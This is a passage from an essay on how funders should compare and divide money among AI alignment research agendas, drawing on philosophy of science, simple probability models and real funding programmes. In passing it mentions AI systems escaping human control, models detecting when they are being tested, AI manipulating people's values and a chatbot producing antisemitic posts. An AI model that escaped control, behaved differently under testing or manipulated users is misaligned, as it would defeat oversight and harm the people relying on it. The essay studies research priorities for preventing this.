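Dai had not thought of this, and checked who had advised Open Philanthropy. The four technical advisers on its MIRI grant were Christiano himself, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. All four had a background in machine learning or favoured an approach based on it. Open Philanthropy had also made a grant to OpenAI, where Christiano and Amodei worked. Dai found no sign that Open Philanthropy had consulted a similar group of people who might be inclined to criticise OpenAI.

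The choice of advisers matters because Dewey relied on them. When he discussed how AI researchers regarded MIRI's work, he called the advisers' assessment probably his most important piece of evidence. A commenter defended the choice of Christiano, who had started out on MIRI's approach before moving towards machine learning and probably knew MIRI's work better than anyone outside the institute. Dai responded by naming eight other contributors to an online forum for that research. None worked for MIRI at the time of the grant, though three had joined since.

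The advisers may still have been right, and they may have moved into machine learning because it was more promising. But four people with similar training are likely to make similar mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The problem is worse when they compare two agendas than when they assess one, because a reviewer can easily treat the gaps in a familiar approach as ordinary research problems and the gaps in an unfamiliar one as reasons to reject it.

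### When a shared objection cancels

In the same interview with Filan, Christiano described plans for alignment as an "or of ands". Any one of several routes would be enough for a good outcome, but each route has several parts that must all work. Some parts, such as interpretability, appear in many of the routes. A shared objection casts doubt on a part that every agenda on the funder's list depends on.

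Let *s* be the chance that people solve the shared problem, and let *q* be the chance that a particular agenda succeeds if they do. An agenda that cannot succeed without a solution has an overall chance of *s* × *q*. Suppose the shared problem is unreliable humans, *s* is 0.5, and *q* is 0.30 for agenda A, 0.20 for B and 0.10 for C. (These figures are invented.) The overall chances are then 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05.

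Now suppose a critic persuades the funder that *s* is 0.1. The chances fall to 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, but A is still the best agenda and still one and a half times as good as B, because multiplying every *q* by the same number doesn't change their order or ratios. A funder who has to pick one of the three can therefore do so without knowing *s*, as long as it isn't zero.

This result still holds under Dewey's adjustment for rival research. Suppose the funder already supports A and wants to know what another agenda would add. B makes a difference only if people solve the shared problem, A fails anyway and B succeeds. If A and B have no other failures in common, the chance of this is 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.07. The same calculation for C gives 0.035. B adds twice as much as C for any value of *s*.

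Cancelling works only if *s* is the same for every agenda and the funder has to choose one of them. The table shows what happens when either condition fails:

| Chance of solving the shared problem | A | B | C | Best agenda | Better than an outside option worth 0.12? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for all three | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 | A | Yes |
| 0.9 for B, 0.5 for A and C | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.05 | B | Yes |
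| 0.3 for all three | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 | A | No |

If *s* is 0.9 for B, the objection mostly doesn't apply to that agenda, perhaps because it relies on people for only a few simple judgements. B overtakes A once its *s* passes 0.75, because its advantage on the shared problem then outweighs A's advantage on everything else.

Christiano's examples show how hard it can be to tell whether *s* is the same for two agendas. If one remedy would make induction reliable both in MIRI's theory and in machine learning, that problem cancels. If Dai was right that MIRI should look for a new ideal instead, either agenda could solve its own version of the problem without the other being solved, and the chances of solving each could be very different. Two problems with the same description therefore cancel only if a solution to one would also solve the other, or at least if the two are equally likely to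 be solved.

In the last row, A is still the best agenda, but the outside option is better, as it is whenever *s* is below 0.4. Dai held a similar view. Dai was more pessimistic than either Christiano or MIRI about whether people could work out what they really value and whether safe AI could match the abilities of unsafe AI. Both agendas depended on these things, so Dai wanted people to also look for other ways to reduce the risk, without abandoning either agenda.

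A shared objection can also change the order if an agenda has benefits that do not depend on its success, because these should count for more when every agenda looks more doubtful. Dewey expected much of the value of his grants to come from the people they brought into the field. Suppose B's training of new researchers is worth an extra 0.03 whatever happens to B. With *s* at 0.5, A still ranks higher, by 0.15 to 0.13. With *s* at 0.2, B ranks higher, by 0.07 to 0.06.

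### Lakatos and Laudan on rival theories

Philosophers of science faced a similar question about when scientists should give up a theory. Lakatos (1970), in *Science as Successful Prediction*, argued against rejecting a theory as soon as an experiment contradicts it, because new theories are "born refuted", inheriting many of the observations that their predecessors could not explain. He held that "there is no falsification before the emergence of a better theory". The better theory must explain what the old one got right and make new predictions, some of which turn out to be true.

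The same fact can therefore be weak evidence against a theory at one time and strong evidence later. Nineteenth-century astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifted slightly more than Newton's theory predicted, but they kept the theory. The discrepancy became strong evidence against Newton's theory only after Einstein's general relativity explained it. Similarly, an objection that no agenda can meet gives a funder no reason to prefer one agenda to another, but once one agenda meets it, the funder has a reason to prefer that one.

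Lakatos compared whole research programmes, each of which is a series of theories built around the same central ideas. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), he called a programme progressive if its successive versions predicted new facts and some of the predictions came true, and degenerating if the changes only explained away past failures. A funder could judge the repairs to an alignment agenda similarly, by asking whether they lead to new successes or only answer the latest objection.

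According to the encyclopedia's entry, Lakatos probably did not mean that scientists should never drop a theory until they have a better one, although some readers have interpreted him that way. He considered Marxism a degenerating programme, and seems to have thought that people could reasonably give it up without another theory of how capitalism would end. Funders can likewise stop supporting a failing agenda before finding a better one.

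Larry Laudan, an American philosopher, came even closer to the idea that shared objections cancel. *Scientific Rationality and Progress* (Moser, 1991) explains that Laudan distinguished problems that no theory has solved from anomalies, which are problems that a theory has failed to solve but a rival has solved. Only anomalies count against a theory when scientists assess how well it solves problems about the world. On this account, unreliable human judgement would not be an anomaly for any agenda until someone showed that one agenda could work despite it. It would then count against all the others.

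Laudan also distinguished accepting a theory from pursuing it. *Scientific Promise* (2026) describes accepting a theory as treating it as if it were true, and pursuing a theory as choosing to work on it. Laudan observed that scientists often pursue theories that are "patently less acceptable" than their rivals. They have to, because a new theory has had less testing than an established one and would otherwise never be tested. A developer who releases an AI system relies on its safety method much as a scientist relies on an accepted theory, while a funder who makes a grant is only pursuing the method.

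Deciding whether to pursue a theory involves more than applying the criteria for acceptance more leniently. *Experiment and the Pursuit of Ugly Models* (2025) points out that scientists who did only that would still always end up working on the best-established theory. *Rationally warranted promise* (2025) gives the example of simplicity, which may be a good reason to investigate a theory further without being enough to justify accepting it. Dewey's recommendation fits this pattern. He gave MIRI's theory only a 10% chance of helping, but he wanted some of the work to continue because others were likely to neglect it and because it might produce evidence that would change his mind.

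According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historicist Theories of Scientific Rationality*, Laudan held that scientists should accept the research tradition that has solved the most problems and pursue the one that is solving them fastest. Suppose one agenda has solved twelve problems in ten years but only one in the past year, while a newer agenda has solved four, all in the past year. Laudan's rule for pursuit favours giving a grant to the newer agenda, even though the older one has solved more problems.

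Laudan measured a theory's effectiveness by the problems it solves minus its anomalies and its conceptual problems, such as vagueness or contradictions. Dai's worry about scrutiny applies to this measure too, because an agenda that few people have criticised will have few recorded problems and will seem more effective than it is.

Laudan's critics have also asked how to count problems. The encyclopedia's entry gives the example of explaining the motions of the planets, which could be one problem or eight, and suggests that the answer may depend on the tradition of whoever is counting. Christiano and Dai had the same difficulty with breaking thought into steps, which Christiano saw as one problem facing both agendas and Dai saw as two.

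Laudan defined a rational choice as one that makes progress in solving problems. Moser's more basic criticism was that scientists need some prior standard of rationality to tell whether a proposed solution is adequate. Alignment researchers have not agreed on such a standard. Soares would not count a method as a solution if it stopped working at the sharp left turn, but researchers who do not expect one might count it. Researchers could therefore agree to compare agendas by the problems each has solved and still choose different agendas.

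## The view that funding should be divided among several agendas

A funder can divide its money among several agendas instead of giving it all to the one it ranks highest. If nobody knows which agenda will work and only one needs to, the funder can hope that at least one of those it supports succeeds. People who take this view judge an agenda by what it adds to the others, so they may fund one that they expect to fail.

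### Krakovna's argument from assumptions

The AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna applied this reasoning to alignment in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research* (2017). Nobody knows what design, algorithms or objectives future AI systems will have, so research on their safety has to start from assumptions. If teams start from different assumptions, some of their work will probably prove useless, but at least one team is more likely to be right. By this argument, an agenda is worth funding if it covers a reasonable assumption that the others leave out, even one that is unlikely to be true.

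Krakovna sorted the assumptions along several axes, one of which is how similar future AI will be to present systems. If a future system learns from rewards as present ones do, it will probably exploit flaws in its rewards in similar but cleverer ways, and remedies tested now may still work. Researchers who expect this similarity tend to run experiments on existing systems. Those who don't expect it tend to reason from first principles or look for safer designs. Krakovna placed safety researchers in industry nearer the first group and MIRI nearer the second.

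Approaches also differ in how abstractly they tackle a problem. To give an AI system good values, developers could write explicit ethical rules, or they could specify only a procedure for the system to work out what to value. Krakovna suggested combining the two. Developers might require breathable air directly, since people agree on it and will go on wanting it, and use abstract methods for vague or disputed ideas such as fairness. Some overlap would help, because a system that failed to recognise air pollution as a kind of harm would still have the rule about air.

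Developers can specify a concept directly or let the system learn it from data. One paper on low-impact AI tried to define a system's effect on the world by dividing the world into about 20 billion variables. Other researchers used human feedback to teach a system to do a backflip, which is hard to define in code. Krakovna wanted work on both approaches, because a direct definition will probably not be enough on its own but can show what the learned version should approximate.

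The last axis, modularity, runs from a single unified agent, which MIRI studied, to a system of many separately trained parts, some of which can limit or check the rest. Krakovna named only Eric Drexler as having done much work that assumes highly modular systems, and listed that assumption as neglected, along with those of less popular learning algorithms and future systems that only partly resemble today's.

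MIRI was Krakovna's main example of an agenda worth keeping for its assumptions. Its research was controversial, but no other group was exploring the same combination of assumptions. Dewey had rated MIRI's theory lower in the same year because a rival might succeed and make it unnecessary. Krakovna argues that if the rival fails, an agenda built on the same assumptions would probably fail too, while one built on different assumptions might survive.

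The argument depends heavily on what counts as "reasonable". Three positions on each of the four axes would give 81 combinations, far more than anyone could support, so a funder would need some estimate of which were likely to be true. A team's work could also be poor even if it covered a neglected assumption.

Krakovna suggested that grant-makers could reject weak proposals and then hold a lottery among the rest. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, explain that such schemes are attractive because they reduce the effect of reviewers' preference for safe and familiar projects. They think a weighted lottery, with better odds for the preferred approaches, might work well. It suits cases where experts really disagree about which options are promising and the field has the resources to explore. The lottery doesn't remove reviewers' biases entirely,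 since reviewers still decide which proposals enter the draw.

### Kitcher's model of divided labour

*The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), by the philosopher Philip Kitcher, gives a mathematical argument for dividing research effort. It imagines chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. Each chemist has a better chance with X-ray photographs than with guesswork and toy models, so each sensibly chooses X-rays. They all fail if the structure could have been found only with the models.

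Kitcher gives each method a number *p*, its chance of success with unlimited staff. In the simpler version of his model, each additional worker helps less than the one before, so that *n* workers have a chance of *p*(1 − e^(−*kn*)), where *k* measures how quickly the method responds to effort. He also assumes that the two methods cannot both succeed, which lets him add their chances together. With *N* workers in all, the best number to put on the stronger method is

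*n* = (*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂) / 2*k*

Dividing the workers is better whenever ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂ is less than *kN*. This happens when there are many workers, when the methods respond quickly to effort, or when one method is not much better than the other.

As an invented example, suppose a funder has twenty researchers and two agendas, one with a *p* of 0.3 and the other with a *p* of 0.1, and *k* is 0.1 for both. With everyone on the stronger agenda, the chance of success is 25.9%. Moving five people to the weaker one raises it to 27.2%, the maximum. An even split gives 25.3%, which is worse than not dividing the researchers. With only ten researchers, the chance of success is highest when all of them work on the stronger agenda. The gain from diversifying in this example is small, and a funder could easily lose it by dividing the researchers too evenly.

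Kitcher also showed that ambition can sometimes lead researchers to divide themselves among methods without anyone directing them. If everyone using a successful method is equally likely to win a prize, each person's chance falls as the method becomes more crowded, and some people will move to the neglected one. But ambition doesn't have this effect in the example above. Each of the twenty researchers on the stronger agenda has a 1.3% chance of the prize, and one who moved alone to the weaker agenda would have about a 1% chance, so nobody would move. If the funder moved five people, each would have a 0.8% chance and could nearly double it by going back. Wu and O'Connor suggest compensating researchers who take on unpromising work, partly because it is unfair to make them bear the risk to their careers.

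These models' exact numbers should not guide a budget. According to *Division of Cognitive Labor*, a summary of work by Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon, slightly weakening two key assumptions makes Kitcher's model and a similar one by Michael Strevens behave quite differently.

### Keeping alternatives until the evidence is in

Kitcher's chemists know from the start how promising each method is, but the philosopher Kevin Zollman modelled scientists who have to find out. Wu and O'Connor compare each scientist in these models to a gambler facing several slot machines with unknown odds. The scientists try whichever option currently looks best, see how well it does, and share the result with some of their colleagues.

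A few unlucky results can make the best option look bad. If everyone hears about them and switches, nobody produces the further results that would correct the mistake. Zollman found that groups in which each scientist heard from fewer colleagues took longer to settle on an option but were more likely to choose the best one, because misleading results didn't reach everyone at once. Communities benefit from transient diversity, which means keeping several options open until they have tested them properly and then giving up the worse ones.

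Zollman's historical example was research on stomach ulcers. Bacteria cause most ulcers, but for decades doctors blamed acid. In the usual account, researchers gave up on bacteria after a large study in 1954 by the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer found none in the stomach. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, analysed papers from the decade before Palmer's study and found that researchers had already abandoned the bacterial theory and had been considering many other causes, including stress and inherited weaknesses, so they weren't choosing between just two theories. The case is therefore poor evidence that scientists share their results too widely, though it still shows what a field can lose by dropping an option too early.

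Kitcher's own example is continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force was strong enough to move the continents. A few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory anyway. Kitcher thought geology was better off because they persisted, even if the evidence at the time was against them.

### What carries over to a funder

Kitcher asked how a "philosopher-monarch" with complete control of the scientific workforce would assign people. A large funder has some of that control. Wu and O'Connor propose that funding bodies spend most of their money on the most promising theories and reserve smaller amounts for the others. They would also give long-term grants to laboratories that work on unpopular ideas, because restarting a line of work can require expensive retraining or new equipment. If a funder can pay some researchers to continue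 regardless of what others find, it doesn't need to keep researchers ignorant of one another's results, although Zollman's models might suggest doing so.

Zollman's assumption that people learn about an option only by working on it also fits alignment fairly well. Without debate experiments, for example, nobody would know how often a debater can fool a judge.

Kitcher's assumption that everyone can recognise a correct answer does not fit alignment research. Chemists can check a proposed structure for a molecule, but an alignment method may appear to work until it is applied to a more capable system, and the people judging it may be wrong. If a funder supports three agendas that all appear to work but only one does, a developer who can't tell them apart and chooses at random has a one-in-three chance of picking the right one. Unreliable human judgment therefore makes it harder to choose among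 a portfolio's results, as well as weakening the agendas themselves.

The other difficulty is that exploration delays agreement, and Wu and O'Connor point out that work on worse options uses money and effort that could have gone to better ones. This matters more to a funder who expects powerful AI within a few years. A funder who believes in Soares's sharp left turn has a different problem, because the decisive evidence may come too late to use.

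### What a portfolio gains under a shared objection

For the three invented agendas from the earlier comparison, *s*, the chance of solving the shared problem, is 0.5, and *q* is 0.30 for A, 0.20 for B and 0.10 for C. If the agendas have no other failures in common and people solve the shared problem, the chance that all three still fail is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.504, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.496. Multiplying by *s* gives an overall chance of 0.248. A alone has a chance of 0.15, so funding B and C as well raises the chance of success by almost two-thirds, but takes three grants instead of one.

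The proportional gain is the same for any *s* above zero, so a shared objection is not an argument against diversifying among these agendas. But it does limit what diversifying can achieve, because every agenda fails if people don't solve the shared problem. With *s* at 0.5, no number of agendas can raise the chance of success above 0.5.

The ceiling has little effect on a small portfolio but matters a great deal for a large one. The next table also uses invented figures, with a *q* of 0.3 for every agenda. In the middle column, all the agendas depend on the same solution. In the right-hand column, each agenda faces its own version of the problem and has a separate 0.5 chance of overcoming it.

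| Number of agendas | Chance that at least one succeeds, same problem for all | Chance that at least one succeeds, separate problems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.96 |

If a funder already supports ten agendas that share the problem, another of the same kind would raise the probability that at least one succeeds by only about 0.004. An agenda that avoided the problem would raise it by about 0.05, twelve times as much, even if its own chance of success were only 0.1, which is lower than the others' *q*. This calculation illustrates Krakovna's argument and shows the value of funding an agenda that avoids the assumption the rest of the portfolio depends on.

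The funder could also try to raise *s*. With ten agendas, raising it from 0.5 to 0.55 would add about 0.05, far more than an eleventh agenda would. With one agenda, the same increase would add 0.015, while a second agenda would add about 0.1. Diversifying is therefore most valuable at first, and work on the shared problem becomes more attractive as the portfolio grows.

### How laboratories and funders divide their effort

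Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes its "portfolio approach" in *Core views on AI safety* (2023). It divided its effort according to how hard alignment might turn out to be. In optimistic scenarios, existing techniques such as training on human feedback are largely sufficient. In intermediate scenarios, catastrophe is possible but enough research could prevent it. In pessimistic scenarios, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, so nobody should build one.

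Anthropic expected its research to matter most in the intermediate scenarios. If alignment was moderately easy, repeated improvements to methods such as Constitutional AI, its version of training on AI feedback, might be enough. If alignment was moderately hard, interpretability seemed the most promising approach. In a pessimistic scenario, Anthropic would collect evidence that safety techniques could not work and raise the alarm.

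Evidence of that kind could be valuable even if every agenda failed, so the ceiling in the calculation above only partly applies to it. People would still have to recognise the evidence and act on it. Anthropic warned that the signs might appear suddenly and be hard to spot, and that a pessimistic scenario could look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems existed.

Anthropic's Alignment Science team later wrote in *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* that its research matters in worlds with a substantial risk of catastrophe from AI. This fits the earlier view that less depends on Anthropic's safety work in optimistic scenarios. The team expects AI to have radically transformed the high-risk worlds, which makes it hard to identify useful technical work to do now.

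Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) covered 21 research areas. The grant-maker, which once employed Dewey and is now called Coefficient Giving, expected to spend about $40 million on them over five months, with most grants between $50,000 and $5 million. It was especially eager to fund eight of the areas, including tests of whether misaligned AI systems could escape human control, and applied a high standard to three others.

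One of the three high-bar areas was "new moonshots for aligning superintelligence". Open Philanthropy wanted to fund entirely new agendas because it acknowledged that perhaps none of the approaches under discussion would be enough for superintelligent systems. Yet it asked applicants who were considering several areas to avoid the high-bar ones. By Krakovna's argument, a new agenda that avoided the weakness shared by all existing ones would deserve a lower bar, though a funder may reasonably expect most such proposals to be poor. Open Philanthropy also said that its list was biased towards areas its evaluators knew and was not meant to rank the most important research.

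Its successor, Coefficient Giving, still considers neglect when making decisions. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, which describes placements offered by a research training programme, lists assessing possible grants for importance, neglectedness and tractability among the trainees' tasks. Trainees may also pitch neglected work to researchers instead of waiting for proposals.

Britain's Alignment Project spreads its money over many small teams. In February 2026, the UK government announced that £27 million would support about 60 projects in eight countries, an average of about £450,000 each (*OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*). OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, and its vice-president of research, Mia Glaese, called for "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches". The UK AI Security Institute, which runs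 the fund, offers up to £1 million per project. The ELLIS Institute in Tübingen (2026) said its grant would pay for five full-time researchers for two years to study whether AI models can tell when people are testing them.

Staff are spread unevenly across the field. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* includes staff estimates for many lines of research, and some of those estimates appear below. The figures are rough because the compilers spent only about two hours on each entry and were not specialists in most of the subjects.

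| Line of research | Estimated full-time staff |
|---|---|
| Reverse engineering neural networks into understandable parts | 100–200 |
| Safeguards that block harmful behaviour while a model is in use | 100 or more |
| Sparse coding, another form of interpretability | 50–100 |
| AI control, or getting useful work safely from AI that may be misaligned | 5–50 |
| Scientist AI | 1–10 |
| Natural abstractions | 1–10 |
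| Learning-theoretic agenda, a mathematical theory of agents and alignment | 3 |

Another count, *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, found about 600 people in technical AI safety, twice the estimate for 2022. It lists MIRI's technical work as having closed in 2024. MIRI was the main organisation working from the assumptions that Krakovna most wanted to keep in the portfolio, and the count found only eight people at the other organisations it classes under agent foundations. But the count places each organisation in only one category, lists one twice, and, as a commenter objected, misses many researchers at universities and other places that don't call themselves AI safety organisations.

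### Thin spreading and minimum scale

Dividing money among many agendas may leave each with too little to achieve anything. In a second version of Kitcher's model, a method's chance of success rises slowly until it has a critical mass of workers, then rises quickly, and finally levels off. If a method has a fraction *x* of the workers it needs to reach its full potential, its chance of success is *p*(3*x*² − 2*x*³), where *p* is its chance of success when it has all of them.

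Suppose again that a funder has twenty researchers and two agendas with *p* at 0.3 and 0.1. If each agenda needs ten people, an even split lets both reach their full potential, for a total chance of 0.4, against 0.3 for putting everyone on the stronger one. If each needs twenty, an even split gets both only halfway, for a total of 0.2, and the funder would do better to put everyone on the stronger agenda. Kitcher's model also suggests that a laboratory could start a neglected agenda by moving to it as a group, since the group can reach a critical mass that one researcher moving alone can't.

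The minimum funding needed differs greatly between agendas. A few mathematicians may be enough to develop a theory, whereas Anthropic argued in 2023 that some methods, including debate, work only on large models. Dividing a fund into sixty grants might leave enough for each theoretical project but too little for each experiment that needs a lot of computing power. The average grant size is therefore weak evidence of whether a fund has spread its money too thinly.

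A small funder doesn't need a portfolio of its own, because what matters is the range of agendas the whole field supports. Wu and O'Connor suggest that if one funder devotes itself to a single topic, others could branch out. A foundation with enough money for one team can add more to the field's portfolio by keeping a neglected agenda going than by giving a little to every popular one. This requires funders to know what the others are funding.

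### Variety in name only

Many of the agendas a funder supports may be variations on a few ideas, which reduces the benefit of dividing the money. Suppose a funder supports ten agendas, each with a *q* of 0.3, that share a problem with *s* at 0.5. If their other weaknesses are independent, the chance of success is 0.49. If the ten are variations on two ideas, and all versions of an idea succeed or fail together, the chance is 0.5 × (1 − 0.7²), or about 0.26, the same as if the funder had supported one agenda for each idea.

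Funders tend to judge variety by visible features, such as topics, countries and academic disciplines. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* groups its questions by discipline, which helps experts find problems that suit them and may bring in new ideas. But an economist and a computer scientist could design very different training schemes that both rely on the same easily fooled human judge. A funder could check for real variety by asking, for each pair of agendas, what discovery would ruin one but not the other. Dung and Mai try to answer this kind of question for existing techniques in their analysis of shared failure modes.

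The agendas in a portfolio can also work against one another, whereas buying shares in two companies doesn't usually make either less likely to succeed. Anthropic, for example, believed that some safety research required the most capable models, but admitted that such work could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. Building those models might be sensible in an optimistic scenario but disastrous in a pessimistic one. A funder should subtract any such harm from what an agenda adds, even if the agenda rests on new assumptions.

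The choice of advisers also affects variety. Dai made this argument about Open Philanthropy's four advisers on MIRI, who all came from machine learning or favoured approaches based on it. The Alignment Project has a more varied advisory board, which includes Yoshua Bengio, who proposed Scientist AI; the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser; a psychologist; and the head of Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI control. The fund's backers include AI developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, which may be less interested in agendas that would require them to abandon the way they build models.

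## The view that the shared problem, or work outside alignment research, should come first

If every agenda relies on human judgement, and human judgement is unreliable, a funder might decide to pay for work on human judgement and values directly, because progress there would help all the agendas at once. Dai has argued for this for many years. A funder might instead decide to stop choosing between agendas and spend the money elsewhere, for instance on slowing AI development. MIRI has taken this course after about two decades spent mainly on technical research.

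### People as an untested part of the system

A trained AI system can work well on familiar inputs and badly on unfamiliar ones, and an attacker can search for inputs that make it fail, called adversarial examples. Dai sees no reason why human values should be free of these faults. People show good sense in familiar situations, but Dai suspects that the range of such situations is small and that people's judgement is bad outside it. Developers who assume that the person in charge is safe and ask only whether the AI will obey are ignoring part of the system they are building.

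Dai gives the example of a computer game that accidentally evolves creatures which seem to be conscious. The player must decide whether it is all right to switch the game off. It might matter whether the player saves the creatures first, or whether identical creatures are living in other copies of the game. Nobody's moral instincts developed in response to cases like these. Leaving the game running isn't a safe choice either, because the computer might do far more good in some other use.

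Dai described two dangers that alignment researchers had neglected. One is that a well-meaning AI could damage people's values by accident. It might give them power faster than they could develop morally, or offer them entertainment far more addictive than today's video games and social media. A system that searches for whatever people like most could in effect be searching for adversarial examples to their values. If people asked it for moral arguments, it could produce wrong but extremely persuasive ones.

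The other danger is deliberate manipulation. In a world with many AI systems, the owner of one could gain by using it to change other people's values. Dai expects this to be easier than defending against it. Developers can train a system to persuade because it is easy to check whether the target has changed their mind. To train a system to defend against manipulation, they would need to know how manipulation differs from useful information, and nobody has a good definition of that difference. People could protect themselves by cutting off all outside contact, but they would lose the conversations that help them improve their values.

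One researcher thought the comparison with machine learning was weaker than it looked, because people can reason explicitly and notice when a case is strange. Explicit reasoning has also worked well in environments very unlike the ones humans evolved in. Dai agreed that instinct and reasoning can check each other, but noted that both can be wrong in the same direction. Cults and conspiracy theories show that ordinary people can already exploit this, and a capable AI would probably be better at it.

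As a remedy, Dai proposes giving an AI a goal that refers to idealised people, such as simulated humans with time to think in a safe, familiar environment. Working out their conclusions would take too much computing power at first, so the AI would learn from real people as a stand-in. If the real people's values later became corrupted, the AI might by then be powerful enough to work out the idealised answer and stop relying on them. Vladimir Slepnev, another researcher, pointed out that the simulated people might guess they were in a simulation and behave differently. Dai noted that they might look after themselves instead of the people they represented.

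### What a narrow definition leaves out

Christiano calls an AI aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. If a user misunderstands their own values and asks for something harmful, an AI that tries to provide it is aligned by this definition. The AI's ability to help the user understand their values, or defend those values against manipulation, counts as competence rather than alignment. Dai worried that people would then treat these problems as less urgent, and that readers who heard an expert was optimistic about "alignment" would think the expert was optimistic about these problems too.

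Korinek and Balwit, in *Aligned with Whom?*, avoid some of this confusion by distinguishing direct alignment, which means that an AI system accomplishes the goals of whoever operates it, from social alignment, which means that it also serves the goals of the wider society. With this distinction, a funder who supports only research on direct alignment can at least see that social alignment is left out.

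Christiano agreed that a definition shouldn't settle priorities, and defended his own with rough estimates. He put the chance of clearly superhuman AI within the equivalent of 20 years at more than a third, and thought that alignment failures would then destroy perhaps 20% of the future's value. That is an expected loss of about 0.3% per year. He guessed that work on how society's values change was about ten times less cost-effective. He thought careful people could already do a good deal to protect their values, for example by letting someone reflect in isolation before taking control of their resources. Most people don't care how their values change, and he doubted that better research would change that.

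Dai thought the risk from corrupted values was about as large as the risk from AI with bad motives, and put both above 20% if superhuman AI arrived in that period. Dai also made an argument that didn't depend on this estimate. About 20 people were then working full time on AI's motives and, as far as Dai knew, nobody was working full time on the corruption of values. Even a problem one-tenth as big should have about a tenth as many people, or two. Christiano said a ratio of ten to one seemed about right. Although they disagreed greatly about the size of the problem, both supported a division of effort very different from the field's actual one.

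### Leaving the philosophy to AI

*The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (Dai, 2019) extends the case from human values to philosophy in general. Dai thinks a good long-term future depends on answering many hard philosophical questions correctly, and lists five ways this might happen:

- People solve the important problems beforehand and build the answers into AI.
- People come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, which Dai calls solving metaphilosophy, and build that understanding into AI.
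- AI learns philosophical reasoning from people or from simulations of them.
- The world stops technological progress after inventing AI and spends thousands or even millions of years thinking.
- AI systems stay corrigible, meaning that they accept correction from their users, and enough users care about philosophy to reach good answers eventually.

Dai considers all of them difficult. One alignment newsletter writer was most hopeful about corrigible AI, partly because it could help people with metaphilosophy. Dai replied that such a system would need to ask its user about many things, and that these questions could corrupt the user. Companies would also have more reason to improve AI's technical skills than its philosophical ones, because customers pay for technical skills. AI could then produce new technologies and new moral problems faster than it helped anyone solve those problems.

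The newsletter writer asked whether these objections applied equally to the first three approaches. Dai thought they didn't, because an AI that understood philosophy for itself, or that used the idealised people as its ultimate guide, might undo the corruption later, whereas a corrigible AI would keep following the corrupted user. Dai's own programme therefore leads to another dispute about whether an objection is shared, and Dai's answer depends on a capacity for repair that nobody has built.

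### Choosing what AI should aim at

A related proposal is to study alignment targets, the goals that people might give a powerful AI if they knew how. Dale and Saad argue in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that human preferences may be a poor target. According to evolutionary debunking arguments, evolution shaped people's moral beliefs in ways that had little to do with whether they were true. If so, aligning AI with those beliefs could cause a catastrophe as easily as prevent one.

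Even an alignment target that sounds fair can have terrible consequences. In one version of coherent extrapolated volition, MIRI's idea of what people would want if they knew more, imaginary delegates would negotiate in a parliament. The proposed rules gave people more influence the more harm they wanted to do to others for its own sake, and this flaw went unnoticed for years. Under some majority voting rules, if 51% of people agreed on everything and mildly preferred that the other 49% suffer, an AI that followed the rule would make that 49% suffer as much as possible. In ordinary politics a majority that tried this would face resistance, but a sufficiently powerful AI might face none.

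Many researchers would leave this question until they have AI assistants to help with it. Supporters of research on targets object that an assistant asked to work out "what we want" must already have some way of settling disagreements about what people want. The more useful the assistant is, the more of the answer its developers may have chosen without noticing. A coalition that controlled powerful AI might also be short of time, and if its leaders expected to lose an election, they might launch a system with the best target then available.

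This research can be useful without finding a good target. Finding a fatal flaw in a popular target makes it less likely that anybody will use it. A funder can therefore expect some results even if the larger question has no answer that everyone would accept.

### Another agenda or the shared problem

The invented figures for three agendas show when work on the shared problem is a better use of money than another agenda. With *s* at 0.5, as before, the three agendas have a 0.248 chance of success overall, or 0.496 if people solve the shared problem. Work that raised *s* by 0.1 would add 0.1 × 0.496, or about 0.050. A fourth agenda with a *q* of 0.1 would make a difference only if people solved the shared problem, the other three failed and the fourth succeeded, so it would add 0.5 × 0.504 × 0.1, or about 0.025. Work on the shared problem is therefore the better use of money if the same amount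 would raise *s* by more than about 0.05.

When *s* is lower, a smaller increase is enough. If *s* is 0.1, the fourth agenda adds only 0.005, and work on the shared problem matches that by raising *s* by 0.01. In both cases *s* has to rise by about a tenth of its current value. Pessimism about the shared problem therefore doesn't justify working on it unless the funder also believes that a grant could improve the odds by a tenth.

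These figures assume that research on an agenda never makes things worse. *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (Dai, 2025) questions this. Dai expects company leaders and politicians to delay releasing an AI until researchers appear to have solved the problems that are easy for them to see. Solving a visible problem therefore brings the release forward and leaves less time for the hidden ones. If a fourth agenda reassured leaders enough to lower *s* by 0.05, it would do slightly more harm than good. Dai concludes that the most important work is to make hidden problems visible, which is almost as good as solving them.

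A commenter doubted that leaders would wait for known problems to be solved before deploying AI. About a week after the "MechaHitler" incident, in which xAI's chatbot Grok produced antisemitic posts, the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI. If leaders ignore problems they can see, solving those problems doesn't bring deployment forward, and exposing hidden ones doesn't delay it. Dai's advice therefore works best with leaders who are careful but poorly informed.

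### A problem may be shared because it is intractable

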